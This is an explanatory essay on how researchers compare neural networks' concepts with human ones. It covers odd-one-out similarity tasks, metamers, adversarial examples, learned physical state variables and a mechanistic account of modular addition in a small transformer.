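To compare networks with people, researchers need to measure how people mentally arrange things. They can read a network's representation of a spoon directly, but they have to infer a person's from her behavior. They could ask her to rate the similarity of a spoon and a ladder from one to ten, but people who find the two equally similar may give different ratings. Many psychologists therefore use a task in which people only have to make a choice.

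### The odd-one-out task

A participant sees pictures of three objects, such as a strawberry, a cherry and a blue bus, and picks the one least like the other two. If she picks the bus, she treats the strawberry and the cherry as the most similar pair. Researchers collect choices on many such triplets and define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, whatever the third object is.

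Several of the main studies use THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* that these objects can form 1.06 billion triplets. People have supplied about 4.7 million choices, or 0.44 per cent of the total, so researchers fit a model to estimate the rest.

The model gives each object a list of weights, one for each of a few dozen dimensions. To get the similarity *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> of objects *i* and *j*, we multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the products. The probability of keeping *i* and *j* together when the third object is *k* is then

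*P* = exp(*S*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / [exp(*S*<sub>*ij*</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>*ik*</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>*jk*</sub>)]

A computer starts with random weights and adjusts them to maximize the probability of the choices people made. No weight may be negative, and the procedure pushes most of them to zero, since most properties do not apply to most objects. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so researchers look at the objects with the highest weights on each one and ask people what those objects have in common.

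Suppose this procedure produces only two dimensions, which people label "fruit" and "red", and that a person and a network have these weights:

| Object | Person (fruit, red) | Network (fruit, red) |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| Cherry | 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| Blue bus | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Banana | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Fire engine | 0, 0.5 | 0, 2 |

For the person, the similarity of the strawberry and the cherry is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.25, and neither has any similarity to the bus, so she picks the bus with a probability of about 0.97. The network does too, because its sum is the same with the two terms swapped. But if we show them a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, the person will keep the two fruits together with a probability of 0.96, and the network will keep the two red things together with the same probability.

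Agreement on the task therefore shows that two systems arrange the tested items similarly, but not that they do so for the same reasons. In ordinary collections of objects, many properties occur together, so two systems could agree on most triplets while relying on different properties. Fitted dimensions can reveal such a difference when a single agreement score would not. But these dimensions are latent variables, like the teacher's "mathematical ability", and a different set might account for the choices about equally well.

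### Same choices, different dimensions

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the odd-one-out task used with people to VGG-16, a vision network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each triplet of images, they calculated which two produced the most similar activity in the network's second-last layer and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then fitted one set of dimensions to these results and another to people's choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

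The similarity tables for people and the network had a correlation of 0.55. Many of the network's dimensions had familiar labels such as "food-related" or "round". Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from a network, judged whether each was mainly semantic (about what a thing is), mainly visual (about how it looks), a mixture or unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, whereas many more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which had also learned from text.

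The familiar labels were also less accurate than they looked. When the researchers generated images to score as high as possible on a dimension, the images generally fitted its label. The researchers then looked for photographs that scored high on a human dimension and low on the matching network dimension, or the reverse. Some photographs of animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while some photographs of cages, mesh and natural objects scored high. Someone who had looked only at the top-scoring images might have concluded that the network had our concept of an animal.

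Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and recorded how much the predicted probabilities changed, to see which dimensions mattered for a choice. People and the network often relied on similar dimensions. But in a sizeable fraction of triplets, they made the same choice based on very different dimensions, as with the strawberry and the cherry. Because the researchers removed dimensions from the fitted model rather than from VGG-16 itself, the result shows which dimensions best account for the network's choices but doesn't identify which parts of the network produced them.

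How closely a vision network matches people also depends on its training and on the concept. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, made many errors even on triplets where human choices were probably very consistent. Networks trained on images with text made almost none on those triplets. Some of the mismatch in earlier vision networks may therefore be due to narrow training more than to any general property of networks.

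*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* breaks down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measures how consistently each dimension reappears in other models. The half of each model's dimensions that reappeared most consistently predicted 42 per cent of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. The more consistent dimensions were also easier for people to interpret. The dimensions that vision models share are therefore closer to human judgement than those peculiar to each model, but 42 per cent is still not far above chance.

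### Objects in language models

Du and colleagues gave the task to two language models that are now several generations old, using descriptions of the objects for GPT-3.5 and pictures for Gemini Pro Vision. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and fitted 66 dimensions, to match the number in an earlier analysis of human choices.

They then tested whether the dimensions contained familiar categories by assigning each of 1,112 objects from 18 categories to the category whose average was closest to it. This gave the right category for 83.4 per cent of objects with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3 per cent with Gemini's and 87.1 per cent with people's, when guessing would give about 10 per cent. The dimensions also predicted 56.7 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets, 63.4 per cent of Gemini's and 64.1 per cent of people's. These last figures measure how well 66 dimensions summarise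 each system's own choices, not how closely the models agree with people.

Both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, as people do. But they lacked several human dimensions, including red, white, tubular and spherical, and had dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock that people did not. Du and colleagues suggest that people may merge vegetables and nuts into one "food" dimension even though they can tell them apart. Appearance counted for less in the language models than in people, whereas it counted for more in VGG-16. Networks therefore don't all seem to differ from people in the same way.

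Du and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.1, two open models whose internal activity they could read. For 48 objects, they compared the similarities implied by each model's choices with the similarities in its internal activity. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choices with human choices | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Model's internal similarities with human choices | 0.42 | 0.49 |
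| Model's choices with its own internal similarities | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Qwen2-VL's choices resembled people's much more than its internal similarities did. One explanation is that plain distances between activity patterns include information irrelevant to the question, which the model doesn't use when it answers. Another is that the model has learned from human writing which things people call similar, but doesn't use that knowledge to organise much else. These correlations fit either explanation, but they show that researchers describing how human-like a language model is should specify whether they mean its answers or its internal activity.

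### Word meanings and the senses

Pictures of objects are a narrow test, because people also have concepts of feelings, actions and abstractions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four language models given the same instructions. People had rated, for instance, how exciting each word was, or how much they experienced the thing it named by smell or by moving their torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images.

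They tested whether a person's ratings were less similar to each model's than to another person's. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model's were less similar.

| Model | Not about the senses or action (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Action (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did best on dimensions such as emotional arousal, which do not concern a particular sense or action. They may have done worse on the others because people don't write down much of what they know about, for example, moving their torso. A shortage of text is probably not the reason, since Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

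A second analysis compared how all the words in each domain were arranged relative to one another. In such an arrangement, "pasta" can be closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even if all three have strong smells. The ranking of domains varied more between models in this analysis. The two GPT models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the non-sensory dimensions (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations), but much less well on action (1.87). The two Google models matched people much less well on both the senses (2.46) and action (2.24), with no significant difference between those two domains.

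Xu and colleagues also found that the models trained on images agreed with people more closely on visual dimensions and related ones such as touch. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as a powerful tool for separating what the senses and language each contribute to concepts. But a clean separation would require models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on emotional and motor dimensions, so it may have been better in other ways too.

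*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) partly conflicts with this pattern. It found that when language models inferred concepts from context, their representations converged on a shared structure that predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity. It concludes that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result if text is enough to learn much of the structure of human concepts but not their sensory and motor detail.

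*The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds a large and consistent gap between the properties that people and 21 language models list for a concept, even when the concept is abstract. It repeats two experiments from cognitive science in which people tended to describe abstract concepts through bodily sensations, emotions and social situations. Someone asked about grief might mention a tight chest. Xu and colleagues found that models come closest to people on dimensions such as emotion, but they used a different task. A model that rates "grief" as unpleasant when asked may still not mention a tight chest unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* also used sparse autoencoders on Gemma models and found internal features related to the senses, bodily states and social life. The gap in those models may therefore arise partly because they don't use information they have when they list properties.

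### Typicality and compression

Categories are useful partly because they compress information by leaving out detail, but more compression leaves less to draw inferences from. Suppose eight kinds of bird, four of waterbird and four of land bird, are equally common in a park. Recording which kind someone saw takes three bits. Recording only whether it was a waterbird or a land bird takes one bit and leaves two bits of uncertainty about the kind. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how language models and people trade off compression against meaning.

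A category label doesn't show typicality, which is how good an example of its category something is. Most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. This affects the inferences they draw, since someone who hears that a bird has got into the kitchen will expect it to fly. Two systems could therefore agree completely about which things are birds and still have rather different concepts of a bird.

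The category test that Du and colleagues used would not detect such a difference. It counts a robin and a penguin as correct if each is closer to the average bird than to the average of any other category, so a model could pass with the penguin nearest the middle and the robin at the edge. To test typicality, researchers would have to rank the birds by their closeness to the average bird and compare that ranking with people's ratings. The vegetable and livestock dimensions in Du and colleagues' models may reflect a difference in compression, since they preserve distinctions that "food" and "animal" lose. But people may also make these finer distinctions without showing them in their judgements about whole objects.

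### Training a network towards human similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the mismatch between vision networks and people depends on how broad the categories are. The researchers collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of image triplet. Coarse triplets had images from three different categories, fine triplets had three images from the same category, and boundary triplets had two images from one category and one from another. The researchers then trained the networks to match human judgements and tested them again.

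| Triplet | Agreement with people before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–58%, with one network at 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before training, some networks matched people very well at category boundaries, which engineers usually train classifiers to find. The networks did much worse at choosing which two of three different categories belonged together. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that had a similar texture, colour or background. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models that handle both language and images, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

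A network can score higher than people do because the columns measure different things. Suppose four of five people pick the lamp and one picks the dog. A network that picks the lamp agrees with the majority and scores 100 per cent. The score for people compares each person with the majority of the other four, so it is 80 per cent because the person who picked the dog disagrees. A network that scores above people matches the typical answer more often than individual people do on average.

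The training had three stages:

1. The researchers took a network that had learned from images and text, and adjusted its representations with a single linear transformation so that they fitted the human choices in THINGS. They also fitted estimates of how divided people would be on each triplet. This raised the network's agreement with people from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, where human consistency would allow about 66.7.
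2. They used this adjusted network as a teacher. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by their adjusted representations and made ten million triplets, most usefully with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability for every possible choice.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values so that it would not lose what it already knew.

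Afterwards, the lizards were closer to other animals and further from the fruit. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The students also got better at tasks other than judging similarity. When learning new categories from one labelled example of each, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

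### Shared categories or learned answers

These results could mean that the students now divide the world more as people do, or that they have learned to predict what people will answer. The second possibility resembles the human simulator, which gives the answers people expect. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the students on estimates of human answers, so we can't tell which has happened just from the students' agreement with more human answers.

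The students' improvement on other tasks is better evidence that the training changed more than their answers about which things belong together. On one dataset of pets, a student's accuracy from a single example rose 2.7-fold. A network that had learned only to answer that dogs belong with cats rather than lamps would have no obvious reason to improve on this task. But some of the improvement might have come from the teacher's training on images and text rather than from the human judgements. People also supplied the labels for these tests, so a network that copies human groupings should do well where the labels match those groupings, even if it has learned nothing else.

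The same problem is clearer in language models. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports a study by Wu and colleagues in which extra training on some human ratings of sensory and motor experience substantially improved language models' own ratings. The models didn't smell or touch anything during that training. It may have taught them to use relevant information from the text they had learned from earlier, or it may have taught them how people tend to fill in the questionnaire. The better ratings don't show which happened, but they also don't show that the models lack the concepts. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people with very limited vision from birth represented colours much as sighted people do, so a system can have much of a concept without the experience that usually comes with it.

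People use concepts to draw inferences as well as to sort things, so a stronger test would change the facts about the objects and check whether a network's sorting changes too. Suppose someone sees an apple, a pear and a candle and picks the candle as the odd one out. If she then learns that the apple is made of wax, she may well pick the pear instead. A vision network that has only learned how people usually group things that look like apples would still pick the candle. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context in similarity judgements, so these models could not pass this kind of test even if they matched every answer people give to the pictures alone.

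Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that perfect agreement with human judgements may not be desirable, because those judgements contain contradictions and may vary between cultures. Training for agreement also rewards a network for dropping a distinction that people do not make, even if the distinction is real and useful. If a network had found a reliable sign of disease that doctors had no name for, training it to group scans as doctors do might make the sign harder to find.

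## Experiments that separate what networks respond to from what people see

Engineers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test examples that resemble its training data. A high score shows that the network has some rule that works on such examples, but many different rules may do so. In Freiesleben's version of the wolf-and-snow example, the classifier has to tell wolves from huskies. Suppose a test set contains these 1,000 photographs:

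| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 490 | 10 |
| Husky | 10 | 490 |

A network that uses only the background gets 980 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 98 per cent. A network that uses the animal's face and makes a few mistakes could get the same score. But on the 20 unusual photographs, the first gets everything wrong and the second gets nearly everything right. Similarity judgements have the same weakness, since people and VGG-16 often made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions. To find out which rule a network uses, researchers have to build cases where the possible rules give different answers.

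If a network does not use our rule, there are two main explanations. It may have another ontology, meaning a single set of variables that differs from ours but describes the situation correctly and works on new problems. Or it may have a patchwork of shortcuts, each of which gives the right answer in some of the training cases. Two drivers who describe a town differently, one by compass bearings and the other by street names, can both find a way around a closed road. A driver who has only memorised the turns for each regular journey is like a network with shortcuts, and arrives on time only while the roads on those routes are open.

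### Metamers

Two inputs are metamers for a system if they are physically different but produce the same response in it. People have metamers too. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the colour receptors in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them:

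1. They ran a natural image through a network and recorded the activity at one stage of processing.
2. They started a new image as random noise.
3. They kept the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the new image to bring its activity at that stage closer to the recorded activity.
4. They accepted the result only if the two sets of activity matched far better than those of two random images would, and the network put both images in the same category.

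Suppose the stage has a single unit, which adds the brightnesses of two pixels. The natural image has brightnesses of 3 and 5, so the unit's value is 8. The noise starts at 7 and 5, which gives 12. Both pixels affect the total equally, so the procedure lowers each by 2 and stops at 5 and 3. The new image has the same total as the natural image, but the difference between its pixels still comes from the noise. In the same way, a metamer of a dog photograph gives the stage's units the same values as the photograph does, but is otherwise arbitrary.

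In these networks, two inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage. If people disregarded the same details as the network, they should still recognise the metamer as a dog. Feather and colleagues asked people to choose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They did not require the metamer to look identical to the photograph, because people can notice differences unrelated to what the object is.

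People's accuracy was lower for metamers from later stages, and it was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard vision networks. Many of these metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. The networks classified these metamers as reliably as the original photographs. Results were similar for vision networks trained without category labels, for networks trained to rely less on texture, and for two speech networks, where people had to identify a word from a list of 793.

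Like people, other networks mostly had trouble recognising a network's metamers, and their success correlated closely with people's. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network disregards some differences particular to it, beyond those its task requires it to disregard. If all vision networks shared one set of non-human categories, we would expect them to recognise each other's metamers, so the result gives little support to that idea. It is also compatible with the convergence that other researchers found, because networks could agree about which natural photographs belong together and still respond differently to noise.

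Metamers are good evidence that a network's categories include things people would exclude, but weaker evidence about how the network classifies ordinary photographs. Engineers do not train image classifiers on noise labelled "not a dog", so training does little to keep such images out of the category. A network could identify dogs in photographs by the same features people use and still classify some noise as a dog.

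Feather and colleagues also tested networks that had been through adversarial training, in which engineers make small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images and train the network to answer correctly anyway. This made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder than natural images. Random changes of the same size did not help in the same way. But resistance to misleading changes did not explain the improvement. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisable metamers was 0.73, mostly because the networks with adversarial training did better on both. Among 25 networks with adversarial training, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

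Five of the ten standard networks were trained on larger datasets than the others and still failed, so a moderate increase in data was not enough to remove the mismatch. These results are several years old and do not show how the much larger models of 2026 would do.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Unlike metamers, which look different to people but produce the same response in a network, adversarial examples look unchanged to people but change the network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that the patterns that cause this are often real properties of the images.

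They define a feature as a function *f* that gives each image a number, scaled to have an average of zero. Suppose there are two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average remains positive after an adversary has made the most damaging change allowed to each image. Here are two invented features for telling cats from dogs:

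| Feature | Average of *y* × *f*(*x*) | Most an allowed change can subtract | Average after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ears | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Faint texture | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

Both features are useful, but only the shape of the ears is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either, because the reward depends only on how well the features predict the label.

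To test whether networks really learn useful features that are not robust, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They picked a new class for each training image. For a photograph of a dog, this might be "cat".
3. They changed the image very slightly, so that the classifier answered "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog.
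4. They labelled the changed image "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat" and every cat "bird". They also repeated the experiment on some of the classes in ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

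| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the labels are random, the dog visible in a picture labelled "cat" is almost no use for predicting the label, because other pictures of dogs have labels such as "ship" and "truck". The images labelled "cat" share the faint pattern that made the first classifier label them "cat", and the new network learns to use this pattern. If real cats also have it, the network will recognise them in ordinary photographs. If the pattern were only a flaw in the first classifier, real cats would not have it, and the new network should do no better than guessing, which would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

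The small changes might have added a trace of visible cat to each picture, and Ilyas and colleagues report Gabriel Goh's finding that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. The fixed rule is a stricter test. Every dog has the label "cat" during training, so a network that relied entirely on visible shapes would learn to label dogs as cats and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent is therefore good evidence that the faint patterns are real properties of the photographs and that networks learn them even when visible shape, an easier cue, is available.

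Different kinds of network also seem to learn some of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the images relabelled by a fixed rule. The better a design then did on ordinary test photographs, the more often adversarial examples made for the original classifier also worked on standard networks of that design. Metamers, by contrast, are often unrecognisable to other networks.

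But the experiment does not show that the patterns belong to another ontology. A shortcut can also work on new photographs from the same collection, as snow does when a network uses it to recognise wolves. Buckner suggests that the patterns are artefacts of a network's processing, and artefacts can be informative too. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to test whether the patterns still predict the right class when the photographs come from another source or the task changes.

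### Other explanations of adversarial examples

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the fragile features are mixed up with ones people can interpret. A network might respond to a small but informative part of an animal, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A tiny change could disrupt that response without affecting the rest of the picture. On this account, the network is responding to something people could easily understand, but it errs by giving a small detail too much weight.

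*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. If they were as useful as an image's ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just the right labels for one classification task. This standard is reasonable because a concept should help with more than one task. A pattern that works in only one is more like what Boge calls a proxy.

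Superposition offers a different kind of explanation. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has units, which it can do by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity. There isn't room for all the directions to be at right angles, so an increase in one feature slightly changes the readings of others. Suppose that the "cat" direction overlaps slightly with the directions of 100 unrelated features, so that raising any of them by 1 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.05. If an adversary raises each by 0.2, a change that could be too small to notice, the reading for "cat" goes up by 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, which might be as much as a real cat would produce.

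If this explanation is right, a network could have only familiar concepts and still make bizarre mistakes because of how it stores them. But superposition does not obviously explain the relabelled-image experiment. If the overlaps were accidents of one network, a second network that learned from them should not get better at recognising real cats. To explain the result, the overlaps would have to be similar in networks trained on the same data, or reflect something that real cats have in common.

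Adversarial examples may also have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use fragile but informative features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for this, citing Preetum Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which did not fool other networks and from which a new network could not learn to classify well. The relabelled-image result still shows that there are informative patterns people don't use. But an adversarial mistake alone does not show that a network, including a current model, has used one.

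### State variables for a double pendulum

A network's variables are easier to compare with ours in physics, where the right answer is often known. State variables are quantities that together fully describe a system's condition and so determine what it will do next. For a swinging pendulum, the arm's angle and turning speed are enough. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, needs two angles and two speeds.

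More than one set of variables can always describe the same system. Suppose that, in suitable units, a pendulum's angle is 3 and its speed is 1. Someone could instead record their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. This loses no information, because half of 4 + 2 is the angle and half of 4 − 2 is the speed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, suggest kinetic and potential energy as another pair, although these don't show which side of the vertical the arm is on.

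Chen and colleagues wanted to find state variables from video alone. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including a double pendulum, a lava lamp and a flame, and trained networks to predict the next two frames from the previous two. A frame contains 49,152 numbers, which the network compressed into a much shorter list. To estimate how many independent quantities varied across these lists, they counted how many lists fell within a given distance of each other. If one quantity varies, the lists lie along a curve, and doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours. If four vary, doubling the distance multiplies the number by roughly 16.

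The method correctly estimated that the rigid double pendulum has four variables. The researchers used a little physics to get this number, rounding their estimates to even numbers because positions and speeds come in pairs. They then trained a second network to compress each list into four numbers and reconstruct the list from them.

The training did not require those four numbers to be the two angles and the two speeds. Chen and colleagues tested whether the numbers carried the same information by training a small network to convert them into the angles and speeds. For comparison, they did the same with four linear summaries of a 64-number list from the first network. The table gives the errors.

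| Quantity | From the four learned variables | From the four linear summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of first arm | 10.3° | 16.9° |
| Angle of second arm | 10.2° | 16.9° |
| Speed of first arm | 88° per second | 197° per second |
| Speed of second arm | 127° per second | 322° per second |

So the learned variables contain much of the textbook information, but the conversion is only approximate. The errors may mean that the variables lost some detail, or that the small network learned the conversion imperfectly. Either way, this is some evidence of another ontology that people can at least partly translate. The variables also made long-range predictions more stable. When the researchers repeatedly fed predictions back in, the pictures stayed recognisable for longer if each prediction passed through the four variables rather than a longer list.

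Some of the strangeness of such variables comes from the training method. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that the learned variables often jumped as the system moved, but changed more gradually when the training included constraints that favoured smoothness. The physical system was the same in both cases, so its behaviour did not force the network to use the more confusing set. An untidy set of variables is therefore not enough to show that a network has discovered different physics.

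### Predicting orbits without the force law

A later experiment on planets supports the other explanation, a patchwork of shortcuts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the sun at a point inside called a focus. This was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force *F* between two bodies, proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that don't involve planets.

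In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it is.

The researchers then tested what else the network had learned by retraining it briefly on new tasks with only a few examples. With so few examples, a network has to extrapolate, and how it does so shows which cases it treats as alike. They also tried this on a simpler problem, in which a walker moves left or right along a row of five squares but can't go beyond either end. Several kinds of network learned to predict legal moves without error. The researchers then assigned each square a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained the networks to give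 the label of the walker's current square. The networks gave the same answer more often for two squares that allow the same moves than for two that allow different moves. They had apparently kept a coarser set of categories, which suited the original task. Models of a board game behaved similarly.

In the main test on planets, Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system and retrained it to predict the rest. It predicted them badly. A simple comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples, so the task was possible.

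They also retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its path, so they included two known forces from each test system. Within a system, only the distance then varied. They used a computer search to find a formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. The search always found Newton's law from the comparison model's predictions, but it found a different formula for each of the network's samples, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>).

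Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks. The strange formulas alone are not strong evidence of this, because such a search will find some formula for any set of inaccurate predictions, and the network may never use it. The retrained network's failure to follow any one law across the samples is better evidence. Force depends on a planet's state however that state is described, so a network with another correct ontology should be able to learn about forces. It might still fail if the conversion from its own variables were too complicated to learn from a few examples. The experiment therefore favours separate rules of thumb, but does not rule out a correct ontology whose variables are hard to convert.

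The researchers ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. Their training data included a great deal of physics, so they probably failed because they didn't identify the numbers as forces, not because they lacked Newton's law. Newer models, which this test didn't include, might do better.

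### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so neighbouring intervals were at first no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. In the trained network, the best linear readout of position accounted for only about 86 per cent of the variation, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represented position this poorly would find it hard to work out distances, let alone forces that depend on them. This is further evidence that the original network lacked a coherent model, but it also suggests that a particular design choice was the cause.

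They then trained new networks on a simpler version of the problem, with one planet and a fixed sun. They gave these networks the coordinates directly and added small random errors during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could recover two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

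| Past positions available | Forces | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method needs only two positions. If no force acted, the planet would repeat its last step. Gravity shifts it towards the sun by about *GM*Δ*t*<sup>2</sup>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *r* is the planet's distance from the sun and Δ*t* is the time between observations. In the researchers' units, *GM* is 1 and Δ*t* is 0.2, so a planet at a distance of 1 shifts by about 0.04. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue around it. This gave better predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others.

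The second method relies on one rule that holds for every orbit in the data, so it is much more like another ontology than a patchwork, although Liu and colleagues describe it as mere curve-fitting. The two descriptions are also easy to translate into each other. In this simulation, where the sun's pull is the same in every case, the ellipse and the planet's current place on it determine the force, and the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse. The descriptions give different predictions only outside the training data. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the planet would no longer follow its ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply. An ontology can therefore be correct for every case in a network's training and still fail on others.

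Probe scores like these do not prove that the network uses the quantity. Even the less suitable description scored about 0.9, because positions, forces and ellipses are closely related. To show that a network uses an ellipse to make its predictions, researchers would have to alter the ellipse it represents and check that the predicted path changes to match. Liu and colleagues also had to know in advance which quantities to look for, as did the researchers who interpreted SciNet.

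## Mechanisms read from inside trained networks

A probe cannot show whether a network uses a quantity, so researchers also try to trace the steps from the network's input to its output. They have made the most progress with small networks that do modular addition, which is ordinary addition except that the numbers start again at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. If the limit, or modulus, is 12, then 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock.

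### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs as examples. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes between 6 and 8. It first memorised its examples and then, after about 10,000 passes through them, began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned.

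The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 90°, and 90° stands for 3. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the method needs no separate rule for starting again after 12.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To combine two angles *A* and *B*, it uses two identities from trigonometry:

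cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

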